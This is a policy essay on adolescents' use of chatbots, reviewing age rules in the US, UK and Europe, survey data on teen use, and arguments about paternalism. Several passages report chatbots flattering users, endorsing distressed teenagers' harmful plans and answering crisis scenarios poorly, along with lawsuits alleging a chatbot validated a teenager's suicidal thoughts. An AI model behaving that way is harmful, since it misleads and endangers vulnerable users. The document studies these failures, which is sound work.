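# Adolescents' access to conversational AI: autonomy, protection and the case for and against age bans

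## The systems, ages and rules in dispute

Conversational AI, usually called a chatbot, is software that answers a person in open-ended dialogue, by text or voice. In *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children*, Olunrewaju cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 64% of American teenagers used chatbots. Governments and companies are now deciding on what terms people under 18 may use them. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that California's governor signed a law in September 2026 that limits minors' time with chatbots and requires operators to alert parents to threats of self-harm. New York followed in October with a law that removes features for under-18s (The Express Tribune, *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children*, 2026). Some companies have gone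 further and stopped serving minors. The dispute concerns adolescents, meaning people aged 10 to 17, and especially those 13 and over, because most services already officially bar younger children.

### Two kinds of chatbot

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained to continue text. *SB 1119* (2026), a staff analysis of California's chatbot bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the training. Developers give a neural network, a mass of adjustable numerical connections, an incomplete passage and have it predict the next fragment. They adjust the connections after a wrong guess and repeat the process until the predictions are good. Later, people judge the model's answers, and developers tune it towards the answers people prefer. This tuning makes the model helpful, but it also makes it more likely to agree with users and flatter them, a tendency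 researchers call sycophancy.

Nobody writes a chatbot's answers in advance, so no one can review what it will write to a particular 14-year-old, as a film classifier can watch a whole film before deciding who may see it. The same underlying model can explain algebra or role-play as a boyfriend, depending on its maker's instructions and what the user types.

Companies sell conversational AI as general-purpose assistants and as companion chatbots. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, helps with many tasks, including homework and advice. A companion chatbot acts as a friend, partner or character in a continuing relationship. The committee's staff cite Replika, Character.AI and Nomi as examples. Users of these products can typically choose a bot's looks and personality and keep it as a friend, lover, mentor or therapist.

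The committee's staff point out that general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots, because they often speak in the first person, use emotional language and recall earlier conversations. A user can ask an assistant to check an equation and, an hour later, tell it about a quarrel with a friend.

Lawmakers have defined the chatbots they want to regulate in different ways. California defines a companion chatbot as one capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Because this definition depends on what a system can do, a general-purpose assistant can meet it even for a user who only asks about algebra. The *GUARD Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, looks at behaviour instead. It treats a chatbot as a companion when it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and, in doing so, shows lasting affection,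 takes part in exchanges where the user discloses emotions, or presents a persistent character as a social being. This definition is narrower, but a cautious company might still wonder whether it covers an assistant that replies kindly to a heartbroken teenager. New York's legislators avoided having to separate companions from other chatbots by covering almost any system that gives ongoing, adaptive replies, with exemptions for customer service, narrow tools and internal business use.

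### Why 13, and why 16 and 18

The usual minimum age in chatbots' terms of service, 13, comes from an American privacy law. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, known as COPPA, requires commercial websites and apps to notify parents and obtain their verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. A company can avoid most of the work of obtaining consent by barring children under 13 in its terms. Chatbot companies, which collect whatever their users type, adopted the same practice.

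Jargon (2022), in *How 13 Became the Internet's Age of Adulthood*, warns that parents may mistake the age threshold of 13 for a film rating like PG-13, when it has nothing to do with content. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, makes the same point in its guidance. It adds that Congress chose to cover children under 13 because they are especially vulnerable to overreaching by marketers and may not understand what online data collection involves.

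The reason COPPA set its threshold at 13 is unclear. The FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions* of 2004 said only that under 13 had often been the standard line between young children and adolescents. Ad Law Access' *Cracks in the Privacy Wall Between Kids and Teens* (2021) can only guess that 13 was chosen as the first year of teenage life or the age of a bar mitzvah. The law's architect, Ed Markey, had wanted parental consent up to 16. IAPP's *COPPA in need of update, increased age requirement* quotes him telling the Wall Street Journal, "It was the best I could do". The UK government's *Growing up in the online world*, a consultation paper of March 2026, cites research that finds no clear developmental milestone at 13. European countries set their own ages for consenting to data processing. Germany and Ireland chose 16 and France chose 15, while young Austrians, Italians and Spaniards can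 consent at 14. The age of 13 came from a legislative compromise over marketing data, so it is weak evidence either way on whether a 13-year-old should be talking to a chatbot.

Companies also enforce it weakly. COPPA does not require a general-audience service to ask users their age, and a service that asks in a neutral way may rely on the birth date the user enters.

The proposed minimum age of 16 comes from the debate over social media. Since 10 December 2025 Australia has required ten social media firms to take reasonable measures to keep under-16s from holding accounts (Lewis Silkin, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*, 2025), and Britain will adopt the same model in spring 2027, according to the UK government's *Fact sheet* (2026). In a non-binding resolution of November 2025, the European Parliament called for the same minimum age for AI companions as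 well as social media and video platforms, with access from 13 if a parent consents (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for an American think tank, objects that legislators are applying ineffective social media measures to chatbots. The objection has some force, because much of the worry about social media concerns endless feeds and contact with strangers, and a conversation with a chatbot involves neither, though it can hold a lonely user's attention in other ways.

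The case for 18 rests on sex and simulated intimacy. Britain plans to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content. The GUARD Act would keep them off AI companions of every kind, on the ground that these products can manipulate emotions and exploit minors' developmental vulnerabilities. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office, reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill unanimously in April 2026. Eighteen is a familiar threshold for sexual material, but there is no settled age for simulated friendship, so setting it at 18 needs a separate argument.

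### From open access to exclusion

The rules on offer run from lenient to strict roughly as follows.

1. *Open access.* Everyone uses the service on the same terms, as when a chatbot answers whoever types and never asks for an age.
2. *Protective defaults.* Safeguards start switched on and some users may switch them off. British ministers plan this for 16- and 17-year-olds on social media, with an overnight block that, as DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) confirms, those users can lift themselves.
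3. *Feature restriction.* Minors keep the service and lose certain functions. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the text of the state's new law, forbids chatbots to profess human emotions to under-18s.
4. *Parental consent.* A parent decides, as in the European Parliament's proposal for users of AI companions between 13 and 16.
5. *Tiers by age.* Access widens in steps. Britain's social media plan shuts out under-16s, admits 16- and 17-year-olds with the defaults on, and leaves adults alone.
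6. *Blanket exclusion.* Everyone below the line stays out, whatever their maturity or purpose. Character.AI announced such a rule for under-18s in October 2025.

The order is only rough, because a consent rule excludes any teenager whose parents refuse. A rule's place on the scale also depends on how broadly one defines "the service". The GUARD Act bars minors completely from AI companions but still lets them use general-purpose assistants, so it can accurately be called a ban, as a critic might, or the removal of one function, as a supporter might.

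### Whom the rule binds

Rules about chatbots and social media nearly always bind the supplier, unlike a night-time curfew that police enforce against teenagers. The British government has promised that no child or parent will face a fine or punishment if a child gets round its restrictions. Under the GUARD Act, a company that lets a minor use an AI companion risks a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation, with no penalty for the minor. New York's penalties, up to $25,000 per violation, also fall on operators. A 12-year-old who types a false birth date breaks a company's terms of service but commits no offence under COPPA.

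Placing the duty on companies has the merit of sparing children punishment, but a teenager whom a company must turn away still loses the service, just as if the law forbade them to use it. How much adolescents lose depends on what the company must do. The GUARD Act would make every chatbot disclose at the start of each conversation, to users of any age, that it is not human, which restricts adolescents very little. Rules about who may use a service restrict them more, and they also affect adults, because a company can exclude minors only by finding out who is one. The same bill would freeze every existing companion account until its holder was verified as an adult.

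Duties on suppliers can also lead companies to exclude young people when no legislature has voted to do so. Thirteen became the internet's minimum age because Congress required parental consent for children under 13, and companies found it easier to exclude them than to get that consent. The Oversight Board's *Governing Chatbots for 13*, a call for evidence from the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, notes that some AI companies have responded to concern about young users by allowing only adults to use their products, without investing in changes that respect younger users' rights.

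### One 15-year-old under each rule

Bridget, a hypothetical 15-year-old, uses a general-purpose assistant for algebra homework. One evening she asks it a question about contraception that she would not ask her parents. Some nights, after falling out with her friends, she stays up past midnight talking to a character on a companion app.

With open access she keeps all of this, but she is also alone with the app at one in the morning, with nobody to notice if the conversation turns dangerous.

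The version of California's bill that the Assembly committee examined in July 2026 consists largely of protective default settings that only a parent could change. These would limit a single conversation to one hour and the day's total to two, silence notifications during set hours, and delete conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to a longer memory. Bridget could still get help with algebra within those limits, but her night-time talks could last only an hour each. The deletion rule would help keep her question about contraception private. If her account were linked to a parent's, though, the company would have to notify the parent within 12 hours when it saw a substantial risk of serious harm, so her privacy would depend on how the company classified what she typed. The bill also requires a parental control that can disable access for children under 16. Bridget is 15, so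 her parents could block her access.

Under New York's feature restrictions, the assistant can still help her with algebra but may not flatter her. It may answer the question about contraception, since nothing on the statute's list forbids health information, but it may not use what she told it about her health more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. It also may not claim to have feelings or a personal relationship with her, or ask unprompted how she is feeling. The list sets no limit on hours of use, so she can still type to a chatbot at one in the morning. These rules barely affect the assistant, but they would leave a company whose whole product is an affectionate character with little to offer her.

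Under a consent rule for all chatbots, Bridget's parents would have to allow or refuse each service as a whole. If they agreed so that she could get help with algebra, they would also be allowing her questions about contraception and her conversations after midnight, whether or not they knew about them. If they refused, she would lose all of these uses, and a girl whose parents are inclined to refuse may be the one who most needs somewhere private to ask. The European Parliament's narrower version covers only AI companions among chatbots, so the late-night app is the only chatbot for which Bridget would need consent.

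A tiered scheme would set the age at which she gains access. If a government applied Britain's social media scheme to companion apps, she could not use hers at 15. At 16 she could, except between midnight and 6am, unless she changed that setting herself. Such a scheme rests on the idea, which also underlies Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989), that adults should direct children less as their capacities grow.

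What she loses under a blanket ban depends on how much it covers. If only companions are banned, she loses the late-night character but should keep the assistant, unless its maker is unsure whether sympathetic replies make it a companion and decides to exclude minors. If all chatbots are banned for under-16s, she loses everything at once. She can learn algebra from a teacher or a textbook, and ask about contraception at a clinic or through a search engine. Company at one in the morning is harder to replace. It is also the use that most worries the people proposing bans, and the one most likely to send her looking for an app that does not check ages.

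Every rule on the scale except open access can take account of Bridget's age. Most use it to set the terms of her access, but blanket exclusion uses it to deny her access altogether, regardless of how sensible she is, what she wants to ask or what her parents think. When, if ever, is being under a certain age enough to justify that? A good reason to keep her off the companion app may not be a good reason to take away the assistant, and what justifies excluding an 11-year-old may not justify excluding a 17-year-old. Anyone who defends a ban has to say which service it covers, where the age limit falls and why a milder rule would not be enough.

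## What chatbots do for adolescents and how they harm them

### Who uses chatbots, and for what

Most American teenagers have used a chatbot. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, recruited through their parents, in September and October 2025, and found that 64% had used one (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*). Of all those surveyed, 57% had used a chatbot to search for information, 54% for help with schoolwork, 47% for fun, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. About three in ten used one daily. Only about half of the parents said their teenager used chatbots, so a fair number did not know.

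Many children start using chatbots well before 13, the usual minimum age. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), from the online safety group Common Sense Media, reports a March 2026 survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17. It found that 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds had ever used a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini, compared with 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17. A second national survey by the same group, of 1,211 children, asked about use in free time. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), published in October, reports that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used one in this way, with the share rising from 36% at age 9 to 55% at 11 and 73% at 13. Some of the younger children may have borrowed a parent's account or used a version made for children, but a great many clearly use chatbots despite the official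 age limit.

The most common purposes are similar in poorer countries, though fewer children use AI there. UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* reports surveys of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of ten countries, among them Brazil, Jordan, Pakistan and Serbia. On average, 38% said they had ever used AI, such as ChatGPT or Snapchat's My AI, and the figure ranged from 18% to 50% between countries. It was 33% at ages 12 to 14 and 44% at 15 to 17. Of those who had used AI, 60% wanted help with homework, 47% wanted information and 11% wanted advice about something that worried them. The surveys ended in early 2025, so use has probably grown since.

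Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions vary widely because researchers define a companion differently. In Pew's survey, 59% of teenagers had used ChatGPT and only 9% had used Character.AI, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. Common Sense Media reported in 2025 that roughly three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. As Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) point out in *I am here for you*, that estimate uses a broad definition that counts ChatGPT as a companion once a teenager talks to it about their day. The three-quarters figure therefore doesn't show how many teenagers use apps like Character.AI.

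The same problem affects estimates of how many adolescents turn to chatbots for comfort. Pew's 12% is the lowest. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a later national survey that found 19.2% among people aged 12 to 21, up from 13.1% a year before. Including 18- to 21-year-olds probably raises the figure, since they sought such advice most often in the earlier estimate (Brown University School of Public Health, *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots*, 2025). The highest figure comes from a survey of 5,500 students by the Jed Foundation, an American suicide-prevention charity, reported in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). It is not a national sample, since the answers came from 21 schools and school districts already enrolled with the charity (Jed Foundation, 2026).

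| Source | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | Americans aged 13–17, autumn 2025 | Emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| HealthDay | Americans aged 12–21, published June 2026 | Help from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Common Sense Media | Americans aged 9–17, March 2026 | Discussing feelings or personal problems with any AI | 37% of AI users, or about 32% of all |
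| NPR, on the Jed survey | Students aged 9–17 in 21 schools and districts, 2025–26 | Schoolwork, and also companionship or help when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | Nearly two-thirds |

A teenager who asks ChatGPT whether one bad chemistry test will ruin their average belongs in the last row but perhaps not the first. A reasonable estimate for American adolescents is between one in eight and one in three.

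### What adolescents gain

About a quarter of all American teenagers told Pew that chatbots were extremely or very helpful for schoolwork, and another quarter said they were somewhat helpful. Only 3% found them of little or no help. Children who struggle seem to rely on them more. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 56% of those who found it hard to stay focused on assignments used AI for schoolwork every week, compared with 45% of the others.

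Chatbots can improve students' practice scores without helping them learn. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students. Classes were randomly assigned to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave hints and held back answers, or with their books alone. Practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor than with books alone. On a later exam without chatbots, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the book group, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as the book group. The harm therefore depended on the chatbot's design, but neither design improved exam scores.

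The clearest benefit of chatbots for adolescents may be information that is awkward to ask for in person. In Common Sense Media's survey, 57% of AI users had asked about their health or body, rising to 75% among 16- and 17-year-olds. Most children would ask a trusted adult first, but 12% would ask a chatbot before any person, as would 27% of those who use AI every day. Bridget's question about contraception is therefore not unusual. However, when adolescents keep these conversations private, nobody can correct a bad answer. In the survey that HealthDay reported, 63% of the young people who took mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody.

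For the audit *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, researchers posed as teenagers and asked two chatbots about weight and eating. The answers were friendly and formulaic. When a supposed teenager kept asking how to lose weight fast, the chatbots sympathised and explained why it was a bad idea at that age but, unlike a school nurse, did not ask for any background. Children may also trust the answers too much. Only 35% of those in Common Sense Media's survey knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones.

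Three-quarters of young AI users have also used it to create images, stories, music or apps, and 40% have used it to practise conversations or social skills. Roughly two in five teenagers who had used AI companions said they had applied such skills in real life, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a school boards association's digest of Common Sense Media's 2025 survey. Nobody checked whether the real conversations went better.

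Chatbots also give some adolescents company. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (Zhu, 2026) sorted 11,083 posts about AI from a Reddit forum for teenagers, written between 2023 and mid-2026. One poster used Character.AI because they had "no one else to talk to". Another felt praised and appreciated by ChatGPT and Gemini, but then decided that "it's just artificial connection". These posters chose to write on one forum, but a survey had similar results. The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care* surveyed more than 1,300 Americans aged 13 to 24, of whom 12% had used generative AI for their mental health. Of those users, 65% said they had no one they trusted to confide in. Young people whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help were two to three times as likely to have used AI this way.

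This shows that isolated young people want the company. It is less clear whether it does them good. Kim and colleagues cite research in which adults reported feeling less lonely after talking to an AI companion, but there is no equivalent for adolescents. When Common Sense Media's survey asked children whom they would talk to first about their feelings, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among the least happy children, 16% chose a chatbot.

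### Sexual content and agreement with harmful ideas

The evidence on sexual content comes from product tests and complaints, and there is no good count of how often such content reaches minors. According to CHC, a Californian children's mental health organisation, Common Sense Media found explicit sexual role-play in companion products and judged them unsuitable for minors. In the group's 2026 survey, 17% of chatbot users aged 9 to 17 said an AI had shown or told them something that was not OK or not meant for their age. Only a third of them had told a trusted adult. The question did not separate sexual content from violence, bad language or other material, so the 17% is not an estimate of how many had encountered sexual content.

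Fake sexual images are a larger problem, and a different one because someone else's use of AI harms the child. UNICEF Innocenti cites an estimate that people used AI tools to turn pictures of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexually explicit fakes within a year. Barring the victim from chatbots would not prevent this, though barring a classmate from the tool might.

Chatbots' tendency to flatter, described earlier, can also lead them to agree with harmful ideas. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, a psychiatrist tested ten public therapy and companion bots with three fictional troubled teenagers. Each teenager asked each bot to endorse two bad plans, such as dropping out of school. The bots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, and none opposed all six it received. The audit used a small, hand-picked set of bots and measured what they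 wrote, not whether real teenagers would act on the advice.

Two experiments give some reason to think that chatbots' advice would influence adolescents. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which adults who had a single conversation with a flattering AI became surer that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to accept responsibility. In the other, adolescents took more risks when an on-screen character encouraged them and fewer when it urged caution. If chatbots have the same effect, they could also be used to encourage caution, and a rule that removed their influence entirely would remove that benefit too.

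### Poor responses in a crisis

The best-known audit, *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025), compares 15 companion chatbots with 10 general-purpose assistants. All 25 were among the most visited consumer chatbots, and the sample excluded services with pornographic content and those built for mental health. One investigator played a teenager in three emergencies adapted from cases used to train doctors, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Testing every chatbot on all three produced 75 conversations.

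Two paediatricians scored the replies without knowing which chatbot wrote them. They rated empathy, clarity and clinical appropriateness on three-point scales, and recorded whether the chatbot recognised that the teenager needed further care and whether it named somewhere to get it. The table gives the share of conversations that received the top score or a yes on each measure.

| Measure | Companion chatbots (45 conversations) | General assistants (30 conversations) |
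|---|---|---|
| Clinically appropriate | 22% | 83% |
| Empathetic | 42% | 93% |
| Understandable | 71% | 97% |
| Recognised the need for further care | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |

The companions did worse on every measure, including empathy, although their makers sell them largely on empathy. One chatbot replied to the sexual assault scenario, "I fear your actions may have attracted unwanted attention", according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*. All ten general assistants had a written company policy on self-harm, compared with seven of the 15 companions.

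Nine of the 15 AI companions in the audit already set their minimum age at 18. But only five of the 15 had any procedure for verifying age, even though the researchers counted typing in a date of birth as one.

Science News also reports Brewster's caution that nobody compared the replies with those of clinicians. For many teenagers, a fairer comparison would be with telling no one. The audit has other limits. An adult researcher played the teenager from a script, each chatbot got one attempt at each scenario, and the team analysed the data between March and July 2025, several generations of models ago. The difference between the two kinds of product is so large that it probably reflects how their makers built and instructed them, but the percentages should not be read as describing chatbots at the end of 2026.

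According to the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, newer chatbots respond much better than older ones when a simulated young person says outright that they want to die, but they do less well with hints. Common Sense Media (2025) tested chatbots on a range of mental health conditions and found that they missed signs scattered through a conversation, lost track of them among side issues and went on giving general advice. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* also describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which testers posed as a 13-year-old who self-harmed and the chatbot gave harmful replies 44% of the time.

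There is a little survey evidence from real users. Of the children who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, 39% told Common Sense Media that a chatbot had pointed them to mental health support, as did 48% of those who were often or sometimes lonely. The other 61% is not a failure rate, because many of those conversations were probably about minor problems, such as an argument with a sister.

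### Emotional dependence

Kim and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's conversational style affects how much it appeals to young adolescents. They recruited 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15 online, and showed parent and child the same two short conversations in random order. In both, a pupil complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encourages them to speak up. One chatbot, which the researchers call relational, writes like a best friend, telling the pupil that it cares, is always there to listen and is proud of them. The other, which they call transparent, mentions that AI has no feelings and talks about what many students go through and what tends to work. The researchers kept the advice similar and the conversations close in length, at 175 and 179 words.

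The children rated each chatbot on five-point scales. Then the children chose the one they would rather use, and the parents chose the one they preferred for their child. Excluding those who wanted neither or were unsure, 67% of the children chose the friend, 14% chose the helper, and the rest liked both equally. Parents also favoured the friend, but by a smaller margin, 53% to 29%. The children's ratings differed most on emotional closeness, with averages of 3.6 for the friend and 2.8 for the helper. They also rated the friend as more human, more likeable and more trustworthy.

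Kim and colleagues conclude that children found the two styles similarly helpful. If so, companies could drop the declarations of friendship without making chatbots seem much less helpful to children. Their figures support this conclusion only weakly. The friend scored 4.29 for helpfulness and the helper 3.88, a wider gap than the one for trust. The gap in helpfulness was not statistically significant in the researchers' model, but that does not show that there was no gap.

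Children who preferred the friend also had poorer family relationships, according to their parents, and reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the helper. On a scale where 50 is the average for a reference group of children, those who preferred the friend scored 51 for anxiety and those who preferred the helper scored 45. The first group was therefore about as anxious as children in general, while the minority who preferred the helper, about 35 children, were less anxious than average. Friendly chatbots seem to attract most children, not only vulnerable ones.

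The study was a randomised experiment, so it gives stronger evidence than a survey would about how a chatbot's style affects first impressions. But the children only read someone else's conversation for a few minutes, and nobody followed them to see whether liking a chatbot led to depending on it.

Evidence on dependence comes from surveys and interviews. One in five young AI users told Common Sense Media that it would be very or somewhat hard to go without AI for a month, as did 42% of daily users. Much of that could be reliance on AI for homework. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that only 11% of teenage users enjoyed AI "a lot", and that only 4% of young people named ChatGPT as the platform they could not live without, compared with 32% of teenagers who named YouTube. These findings do not suggest widespread infatuation. However, Nagata and colleagues cite interview studies in which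 some adolescents and young adults describe attachment, distress when they stop, and repeated failures to cut down. These problems are serious for those who have them, but interviews cannot show how common they are.

### Sleep, friends and practice in thinking

Chatbots are available at any hour, and using them takes time from other activities. In their review, Nagata and colleagues report that problematic use is associated with poor sleep, trouble with friends and loneliness. These findings all come from questionnaires, most of which participants answered only once. In Common Sense Media's survey, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Daily users rated their happiness at 7.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for those who never used AI.

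Other figures are less alarming. According to CSBA, 80% of teenagers who use AI companions still spend more time with their real friends, though it would be good to know more about the other 20%. On days when children use AI in their free time, they spend about an hour on it, out of a typical daily total of eight hours of screen entertainment for teenagers and five for children aged 9 to 12. That average doesn't show how many children are, like Bridget, still typing at one in the morning.

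Researchers have observed this displacement in classrooms. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026), a review of 100 studies, describes pupils who took their questions to the AI instead of their classmates, and quiet students who asked teachers even less than before. The studies behind these findings were small and covered particular lessons, some with purpose-built systems, so they show that displacement can happen but not how common it is.

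The evidence is stronger for loss of practice in thinking than for the other harms, because in the Turkish trial students who could get answers on demand did worse once they were on their own. According to Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), 70% of American teenagers use AI for schoolwork, and nearly two-thirds of those use it in ways that hand over critical thinking. Pew's figures suggest that heavy delegation is rarer, with 10% doing all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. Some teenagers notice the problem, including a poster in Zhu's study who complained of being stressed "because I actually am trying" while everyone else in the class used AI. This harm comes mainly from general-purpose assistants, which did best in the crisis audit, so rules about companions would not address it.

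### The deaths and the lawsuits

Several families have sued chatbot companies after an adolescent's suicide. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in federal court in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that the app's characters had drawn him into an intense and sexualised emotional relationship and that the company had released a dangerous product to children. The company argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept that argument at that stage and let most of the claims proceed. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. One of the Colorado cases concerned the suicide of a 13-year-old girl.

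In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him information related to self-harm, as Saha and colleagues recount. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him many times to seek help. The same month, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California, one over the death of a 17-year-old and six concerning adults.

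Cases like these show what a chatbot wrote, because the conversations survive. Kim and colleagues note that the transcripts in the widely reported cases contain intimate, highly affirming language and sometimes agreement with the user's darkest thoughts. But the cases are poor evidence of what would have happened without the chatbot, because a complaint gives one side's account and a settlement ends a case without a court deciding whether the product caused the death. A handful of cases also cannot establish how often chatbots cause harm, since tens of millions of young people use them and some of those who come to harm would have been in danger anyway.

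### Cause, time and age

The Jed survey found worse mental health, and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts, among students who used AI when distressed. This could mean that chatbots make adolescents unhappy or that unhappy adolescents use chatbots more. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the data could not show which came first, which is a limit of any survey that questions each person only once.

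Nagata and colleagues found one study, conducted in China, that followed the same adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health afterwards. This supports the view that distress comes first, but it is a single study, and Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest the link may run both ways. Nagata and colleagues also report, mostly from research on students and young adults, that poor mental health is associated with using AI for emotional support but generally not with using it for learning. A ban on all chatbots would therefore also block a great deal of use that nobody has linked to distress.

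Long-term effects are unknown because chatbots like ChatGPT are too new. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so even a child who started using it at 13 in its first weeks is only about 17 now, and the chatbots of that first year were very different from today's. In *Beyond algorithms*, an essay for UNICEF, Vosloo and Aptel (2025) wrote that little was known about how chatbots affect children's social, emotional and cognitive development, and argued that doubtful features should be kept from children in the meantime. Most of the safeguards in the studies that Saha and colleagues reviewed were only proposals. Researchers had evaluated few of the rest, often for technical accuracy rather than for whether they reduced harm to children.

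The differences between 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds matter most for setting an age limit. Older adolescents use chatbots more, and for more personal matters. Among AI users, 48% of those aged 16 and 17 have discussed feelings or personal problems with a chatbot, compared with 39% of those aged 13 to 15. Younger adolescents may be easier to mislead. They trusted AI companions significantly more than older teenagers did in Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, as CHC reports. Kim and colleagues found that trust in the friendly chatbot fell slightly with age, but older participants did not see it as less human. Their study included nobody over 15. The crisis audit reports no comparison between younger and older teenagers. Nobody has measured harm from the same chatbot at each age from 13 to 17, so legislators who set the limit at 16 or 18 cannot derive the age from this research and have to rely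 on general evidence about how judgement develops.

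## Adolescent autonomy and when paternalism is justified

If the claims in the lawsuits are true, chatbots harm adults as well as adolescents, yet the GUARD Act would leave adults free to use any companion chatbot. Lawmakers who treat the two groups differently assume that adults may take risks with their own lives and teenagers may not. Paternalism means limiting someone's choices for their own good, and most philosophers who object to it make an exception for children. That exception is easy to defend for a six-year-old, harder for a 15-year-old and harder still for a 17-year-old.

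### What autonomy means

Autonomy means governing oneself, but writers use the word for three different things. It can mean the capacity to understand a choice, weigh it and act on the decision. It can mean a right to make certain decisions, which other people must respect even when they expect a bad choice. And it can mean a future good, the self-directed adult life that childhood prepares people for.

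People often confuse different meanings of autonomy. LaFollette (1998), in *Circumscribed Autonomy*, separates the capacity for autonomy (descriptive autonomy) from the right to it (normative autonomy) and complains that people treat both as all or nothing. They notice that a child reasons less well than most adults and conclude that the child should have no say at all. A similar confusion arises when people defend a ban as protecting teenagers' autonomy. The ban may serve the adults they will become, but it still takes a choice away from the teenagers now.

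Soft paternalism stops only those choices that are not really the person's own, while hard paternalism overrides choices that are. In John Stuart Mill's standard example of the soft form, a bystander grabs a man who is about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. This does not thwart the man's will, because he does not want to fall into the river. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg later developed the idea into a theory. As Franklin-Hall (2013) explains in *On Becoming an Adult*, Feinberg recognised two main grounds for setting a choice aside, that the person couldn't help it or that they didn't really know what they were doing. The first ground covers coercion and powerful addiction, but not ordinary weakness of will.

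Suppose a 14-year-old believes that a real person is typing her AI companion's messages. Pausing the conversation until she has read a notice that the companion is a program is soft paternalism. If she already knows it is a program, can stop when she likes and enjoys it, taking it away for her own good is hard paternalism, which needs a stronger justification.

### Mill's exception for the young

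In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may coerce an adult to prevent harm to others but never merely for the adult's own good. He did not extend this principle to children or anyone else below the legal age of adulthood. In Franklin-Hall's summary, Mill reasoned that adults know their own goals, feelings and circumstances, so outsiders who interfere tend to do so in the wrong place. Adults also benefit from making their own choices. Children, he thought, know less about the world and themselves, and benefit more from protection.

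This reasoning depends on how well people choose, but many adults choose badly. Franklin-Hall cites psychological research in which people judged probabilities poorly and mispredicted their own feelings. If poor judgement is enough to justify interference, a government could take chatbots away from many adults. If it isn't enough for adults, a 16-year-old can fairly ask why it is enough in her case. Mill gave a partial answer, writing that society controls people throughout childhood and has itself to blame if it lets them grow up incapable of rational conduct. This answer depends on a person's stage of life rather than ability, and it anticipates Franklin-Hall's own position.

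### Keeping the future open

In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), Feinberg argued that children hold many rights in trust until they are able to use them, including rights to choose a career, a faith or a partner. These rights can be violated in advance, as cutting off an infant's legs would violate its right to walk down the street one day. Adults therefore have a duty to keep the important options open until the child can choose among them, which sometimes means stopping the child from closing them. Feinberg aimed the argument largely at parents, such as those who would end a child's schooling early for religious reasons.

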